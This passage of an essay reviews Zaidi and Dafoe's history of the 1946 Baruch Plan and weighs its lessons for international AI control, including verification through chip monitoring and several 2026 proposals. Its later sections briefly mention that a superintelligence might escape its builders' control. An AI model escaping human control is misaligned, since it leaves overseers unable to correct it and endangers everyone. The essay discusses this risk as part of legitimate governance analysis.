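Zaidi and Dafoe quote the historian Barton Bernstein's judgment that in 1946 the scientists gave far more thought to winning civilian control than to American plans for international control. The fight also divided them, with Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supporting the May-Johnson Bill and most of the scientists below them opposing it. In Congress, Republicans and conservatives who backed the military on the domestic law tended to side with it on international control too. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the split would have been milder if the two debates had not overlapped.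 That may be true, but the military also had its own reasons for wanting to keep the bomb.

Scientists also lacked access to the people who made the final decisions. Kennan reported in August 1946 that the scientists were politically as "innocent as six-year-old maidens". In October 1945, Oppenheimer had told Truman that he felt he had blood on his own hands, and Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist". Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) recounts an interview in which Acheson remembered Truman telling him never to "bring that damn fool in here again". Zaidi and Dafoe write that Truman kept Oppenheimer away from policymaking after the meeting. That cannot be right, because Oppenheimer drafted the government's most detailed plan a few months later and in 1947 became chairman of the new Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee. But neither he nor any other scientist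 was in Truman's inner circle when the president chose someone to present the plan.

### Why Truman chose Baruch

Truman chose Baruch mainly to satisfy Congress and conservative opinion. Baruch was 75, famous, and trusted by both parties. According to Wu, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once he had stated in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without the consent of Congress. The appointment gave the administration some room to negotiate, but it also handed policy to a man who knew little about atomic energy.

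Baruch was annoyed that the State Department had published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, because it seemed to settle American policy before he started. He refused to be a "messenger boy". After talking to Truman and Byrnes, he was satisfied that his views would count. He and Truman later disagreed about how much power he had been given, and Truman recalled that Baruch wanted "public recognition".

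Baruch picked associates as his advisers: the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, the journalist Herbert Swope and the mining engineer Fred Searls. Richard Tolman, who had advised Groves, handled the science. Baruch asked Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's consultants to stay on, but they declined, partly because they wanted to remain free to criticize him. Hancock did not regret their refusal, since he thought scientists were "unbending and calculating" and feared they would bring those traits to diplomacy.

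Zaidi and Dafoe report that Truman soon regretted appointing Baruch. In a public letter accepting Baruch's resignation in January 1947, Truman praised his "skill and patience" and called the UNAEC vote a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal, but a letter of thanks is weak evidence of what a president thinks.

### The stand on the veto

Baruch disagreed with the consultants about what would happen after a violation. They assumed that a government that seized an ADA plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, and that other countries could go to war with conventional weapons in the meantime. Baruch estimated the warning time at three months to a year, and thought new technology might shorten it. Lilienthal agreed that the plan would only provide warning, but he and Acheson argued that nobody could have absolute security. Baruch insisted on penalties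 that no country could veto. Truman approved them, although the consultants and Acheson's committee unanimously opposed them.

This demand was awkward for the United States. Its negotiators had supported the veto when they helped write the UN Charter, because the administration would not let anyone else order American forces into action.

Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Wallace all thought the demand to give up the veto was pointless. The only real penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and no Security Council vote could stop the other countries from fighting. Wallace wrote that they would be "free to take what action they feel is necessary". Zaidi and Dafoe agree with the critics. Wellerstein is kinder to Baruch, and thinks later disputes under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, show that many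 of his changes were "pretty astute". Both judgments can be correct. A veto would not have protected the Soviet Union from a war over atomic weapons, but a great power can use one to shield a smaller country from penalties short of war. In 1946, though, the country that mattered was the Soviet Union. Baruch was asking it to give up a right it prized for very little extra security, and he had praised the idea so strongly in public that he could not easily drop it.

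Wu offers another reason for Baruch's stubbornness. Baruch had first wanted to negotiate the abolition of all major weapons, but Byrnes told him that this would be "a serious mistake", and a member of the Senate's atomic energy committee told him to "stick to his knitting". He may have wanted the atomic energy agreement to be as tight as possible because he couldn't negotiate a broader one. The Soviets later proposed general disarmament themselves.

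### A sincere offer or propaganda?

Historians disagree about whether Baruch wanted an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe write that historians "largely conclude" that he and his advisers thought their plan was the best the United States could safely offer, and preferred no deal to a softer one. A footnote gives the alternative view, that he designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Zaidi and Dafoe cite the same book, Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid*, for both views, so their claim that historians largely favor the first has thin support.

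The arguments inside the government suggest that the plan was sincere, at least at the start. Baruch fought for penalties in private, against colleagues, with no audience to impress. But Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, quotes Oppenheimer's later verdict that the plan was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, says in the same article that people generally accepted at the time that the Soviets would refuse, though Baruch could have expected a refusal and still meant his terms.

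By September 1946 Baruch was telling Truman that he saw no prospect of agreement, and in November the Americans got the UNAEC to agree to report by the end of the year. From then on he seems to have been building a record against the Soviets. This worked, as Americans came away believing that they had shown they were willing to disarm and that Moscow had prevented it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*.

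Recent work has been more favorable to Truman than to Baruch. Eric Ross, in his review of Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), reports that Truman hoped to avoid an arms race and resisted military control of the bomb as far as politics allowed. The review lists choosing Baruch among Truman's "notable missteps". Ross's description of Truman is hard to reconcile with Zaidi and Dafoe's account, in which Truman gave way to public opinion after the spy scare and stopped supporting civilian control. The most striking evidence in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein's own summary of the book, is from July 1948, when Truman told military leaders that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and refused to let them have it. This shows how much he disliked the idea of using the bomb, but not that he would have given it up in 1946, when he was warning Baruch against doing so.

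### How much these failings mattered

Zaidi and Dafoe think the fight over the Atomic Energy Act did more harm than good, and that someone who knew and cared more about international control might have been a better choice than Baruch. They still doubt that better policymaking would have produced an agreement, partly because the strategic problem itself caused much of the confusion.

Of these failings, Groves's forecast has the strongest case for being a main cause. It was a large part of why American officials were not very worried about an arms race, and Zaidi and Dafoe count that lack of worry among the reasons the United States did not want a deal badly enough. If officials had expected a Soviet bomb by 1949, they might have tried harder to get an agreement, but they might also have been more willing to attack the Soviet Union first.

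## What does the study advise for AI, and does the comparison hold?

Zaidi and Dafoe give general advice to anyone who wants to control a powerful technology. They do not design a treaty for AI or specify which systems it should cover, who would inspect them, or how to punish a country that cheated. They call historical episodes like the Baruch Plan "sources of inspiration" and say that none is a clean analogy.

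Their advice comes down to this:

- Have radical proposals ready. Governments take them seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis.
- Build coalitions of people with different motives, and find a "political entrepreneur" to hold them together. Officials close to retirement may be willing to back idealistic policies.
- Win over realists, whose support can be crucial, but expect some of them to drop out.
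- Limit secrecy. Governments should consult a wide range of people before extending it, and be wary of warnings about imminent threats.
- Campaign in public, with the help of well-known supporters.
- Give technical experts a central role in drafting proposals, and encourage them to learn politics, which may be a better use of their time than more research.
- Work out what each side could lose by cooperating, because governments often do not state these risks openly.

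Some of these points conflict. Scientists won over the public in late 1945, but the spy scare frightened it a few months later. The experts who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report also put their hopes in denaturing. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that secrecy sometimes helps because it lets leaders make offers that a hawkish public would punish, and they cite Nixon's opening to China and the Oslo Accords as examples.

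If the failure of 1946 was overdetermined, better coalitions and less secrecy would not have saved the plan, which casts doubt on the study's advice. But strategic obstacles differ from case to case, and better policymaking might close a smaller gap than the one between Truman and Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe also draw their lessons from how officials behaved during the episode, and officials may behave in similar ways when an agreement is within reach. Still, the study includes no case in which good policymaking led to an agreement, so its support for the advice is limited. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that others study later treaties on missiles and on chemical and biological weapons, which could help test the advice.

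### How atomic energy and AI differ

Zaidi and Dafoe list eleven differences between the nuclear and AI cases that weaken lessons carried from one to the other. The first seven concern the technologies, and the last four concern the historical setting.

| | Atomic energy | AI, as of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | States funded and controlled it | Companies lead, and would probably continue whatever governments did |
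| **Secrecy** | Closely guarded, apart from the basic science | More public, international and widely held |
| **Economic role** | Unclear value, few sites | Already important, with lower barriers to entry |
| **Visibility of risk** | Easy to see how it could be dangerous | Accident risks are subtle or sound fantastic |
| **Safety** | Bombs and reactors do not adapt | AI systems are complex and adaptive |
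| **Verification** | Outsiders can detect tests and missile deployments | Harder |
| **Strategic value** | Levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack | No obvious plateau |
| **Setting** | The end of a catastrophic war | No such war |
| **Example of harm** | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Perhaps none before governments have to act |
| **Great powers** | Recent allies with incompatible systems | Less zero-sum relations |
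| **Knowledge of each other** | Little | More |

Zaidi and Dafoe do not say whether each difference makes AI easier or harder to control. Most make it harder, but the last two should make it easier.

The rows on verification and strategic value compare AI with nuclear weapons from a later period than 1946. In 1946 there were no intercontinental missiles to count and no system for detecting Soviet tests, and the consultants had just concluded that inspection could not be relied on. Strategic value had not leveled off either, since the United States had a handful of bombs and the Soviet Union had none. In these two respects, AI today resembles atomic energy in 1946 more closely than the list suggests. This makes the Baruch Plan a better comparison for AI and the successful treaties of the 1970s and 1980s a worse one.

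### Companies and secrecy in 2026

Companies still build the leading AI systems. On 23 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for safeguards on the technology their companies were developing (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). In 1946 the American government owned the bomb plants and could offer to hand them over. A government today would have to bind private companies first. Export controls on advanced chips give it some power over them, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the United States has repeatedly loosened those controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

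Companies also influence how governments see their rivals. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organizations tied to the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. General Groves instead used his inside information to persuade officials that the Soviets were far behind. Outsiders have had trouble checking the claims in both cases.

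The difference in secrecy between AI and the bomb has narrowed. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see in AI the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, but AI Futures' *Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal by a group of AI forecasters, describes companies "racing each other in secrecy". Both can be right, because governments hide less about AI than they once did about the bomb, while companies hide a good deal about their best models. If only a company's staff know how fast its systems are improving, officials have to trust its forecasts, much as Truman trusted Groves's.

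More secrecy also might not hold rivals back. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued, based on Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would not stop the key ideas of AI from leaking. A country could therefore damage its own decision-making through secrecy and still have competitors close behind.

### Verifying an AI agreement

Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapons technologies and found two properties that affect whether countries can agree to limit them. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. The harder this is, the more inspection an agreement needs. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more an inspector learns about things the agreement does not cover.

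Arms control was least successful for technologies that were widespread and whose military and civilian uses looked alike, such as drones, cyber weapons and modern space technology. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The only agreement in this group, the Biological Weapons Convention, had serious verification problems.

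Nuclear technology has only the first problem. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but countries use nuclear technology in few places, so inspectors at a nuclear plant see little else of military value. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why so many countries accepted inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Soviet fears in 1946 can fit this explanation, because inspectors under the Baruch Plan would have searched the whole country for undeclared mines and plants, and seen far more than they would on visits to known power stations.

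AI probably has both problems. The same data center can run one model for a hospital and another for an army, and businesses and armed forces use AI for many different tasks. Vaynman and Volpe did not include technologies that merely support weapons in their comparison, so placing AI in the worst group is an inference from their argument.

One way around this is to monitor chips instead of software. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several works that take this approach. Baker (2023) argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control if countries concentrated on chips and developed the methods early. Sastry and colleagues (2024) note that a few suppliers dominate the production of advanced chips, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they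 are not radioactive. And once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), others can copy the model without repeating the training. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Monitoring chips may therefore help only temporarily.

Countries can also make the military and civilian versions of a technology easier to tell apart. When the missile-freeze talks failed in 1964, military missiles and space rockets still used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos and the space rockets launched from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe give this change more weight than satellites in explaining the agreements that followed. Hatz reports that Hickey (2024) similarly suggests developers make permitted and restricted AI systems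 technically easier to distinguish. This is harder with a general-purpose model, because its use depends on what people ask it to do.

Existing agreements give reasons for caution. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five international arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and concluded that verification was essential. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program while belonging to the convention banning such weapons, and defectors exposed the program. The United States rejected a proposed method of verifying compliance with that convention because it might have revealed proprietary information, and AI companies could easily raise the same objection. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, citing Western support for Ukraine. Acheson had worried in 1946 that an unrelated quarrel could cause this kind of breakdown.

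### Does AI's strategic value level off?

Experts still disagree about whether AI has a plateau. Rendall and colleagues report the view that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world, perhaps by finding its rival's submarines or building a perfect missile defense. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could work even against a superintelligence. If Fearon is right, existing nuclear arsenals limit how much a country can gain from a lead in AI. Leaders might still act on the fear of falling behind, whether or not it is justified.

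Some strategists want to create a plateau on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose proposal Hatz describes, think each power could deter the others from seeking dominance by threatening to attack their AI infrastructure. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would work reliably, and bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centers could start a nuclear war. The idea resembles the preventive strikes that some American generals wanted in the 1940s, but now both sides could retaliate.

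Rendall and colleagues also stress that the winner of an AI race could lose control of its own AI, a danger with no real counterpart in 1946. This danger gives rivals a reason to help each other, since no country gains if another builds a superintelligence it cannot control. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and governments could share AI safety research in the same way. But according to Hatz, Ding (2024) found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

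### How other researchers have used the comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Only a handful cover the 1940s. Most of the others cover later institutions and treaties, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the NPT, or the regulation of nuclear power. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, is mostly software, and is developed by private companies. Hatz answers that nuclear history can be useful without a close match, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what may fail, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

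This defense works better for concepts and proposals than for warnings. People can borrow the idea of deterrence, or take courage from Oppenheimer's boldness, however different AI is from nuclear weapons. But a warning from 1946 applies to AI only if the causes of that failure are present again. Hatz counts it as a lesson when researchers find that an IAEA for AI would not work, but they learn much of that by studying AI. Hatz also selected works that use nuclear cases to make recommendations about AI, and researchers who do that unsurprisingly find the comparison useful.

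Governments disagreed about the risks of nuclear weapons in 1945, as they do about AI now. The public was frightened, but many American officials and, it seems, Stalin were not very worried about an arms race. This weakens the objection, found in several of these works, that Hiroshima produced a worldwide agreement about danger that AI lacks.

Two of the works that Hatz discusses take the lessons of 1946 in other directions:

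- Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. They warn that rivals will not see an AI plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the same unfairness but are more pessimistic, since they doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of control. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If AI has no plateau, its leading powers may never reach that position.
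- Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, which Zaidi and Dafoe treat mainly as evidence of how far a debate can go. They also propose "NPT+", under which a limited number of countries would have advanced AI, follow rules on its use and share the benefits. It might need less intrusive monitoring than a full monopoly. Hatz points out that such a club could deepen the divide between countries with the technology and those without it, a complaint people already make about the NPT.

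### Two proposals from 2026

Zaidi and Dafoe's account of 1946 suggests three questions about any plan for controlling AI: who gives up what first, whether each side can check on the other without exposing itself, and whether the people proposing the plan are sincere.

The company heads' appeal to the Security Council in September leaves the first question open. ABC News reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for the risks of misuse and loss of control. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Neither is reported to have proposed an order of steps or said what the leading country should give up. In this respect, the appeal is closer to Bohr's 1944 warning than to Baruch's plan.

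Amodei at least named verification as a problem to solve. Testing what a model can do requires access to it, and companies and governments would most want to protect the most dangerous models. An international tester would therefore face a version of the transparency-security trade-off.

Their sincerity is hard to judge from speeches. A company head who fears the technology but expects competitors to build it anyway has good reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, but one who only wants credit for caution could make the same speech. AI Futures guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand the danger and are going ahead because they see themselves as the lesser evil. A company's willingness to accept outside inspection that slowed it down would be better evidence.

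Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about controlling AI did not justify pausing it or constraining it through new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against cliques and countries seeking "digital hegemony", much as Soviet officials had complained about American domination. The United States, the leading power, had at least offered a plan in 1946, whatever its motives, but in 2026 it was refusing the control that companies were asking for. Anyone following Zaidi and Dafoe's advice would therefore have to start with the realists in Washington.

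AI Futures gives much more definite answers. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and each side can destroy the other's computing power. The group recommends this course but does not expect it to happen.

This nearly reverses Baruch's order, because the leading country gives away its knowledge early. If the deal then broke down, nobody could take back the published research. The fallback would be the threat to computing power, much as the consultants of 1946 relied on spreading plants across several countries. Full openness would also make inspection easier, since inspectors would find fewer research secrets to steal, but each side would still have to look for hidden projects.

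The plan meets Boudreaux and colleagues' test of fairness far better than Baruch's did, because it lets rivals catch up. For the same reason, it would be hard to persuade the US government to accept it. In 1946 the government would not disarm early, even though no rival had the bomb.
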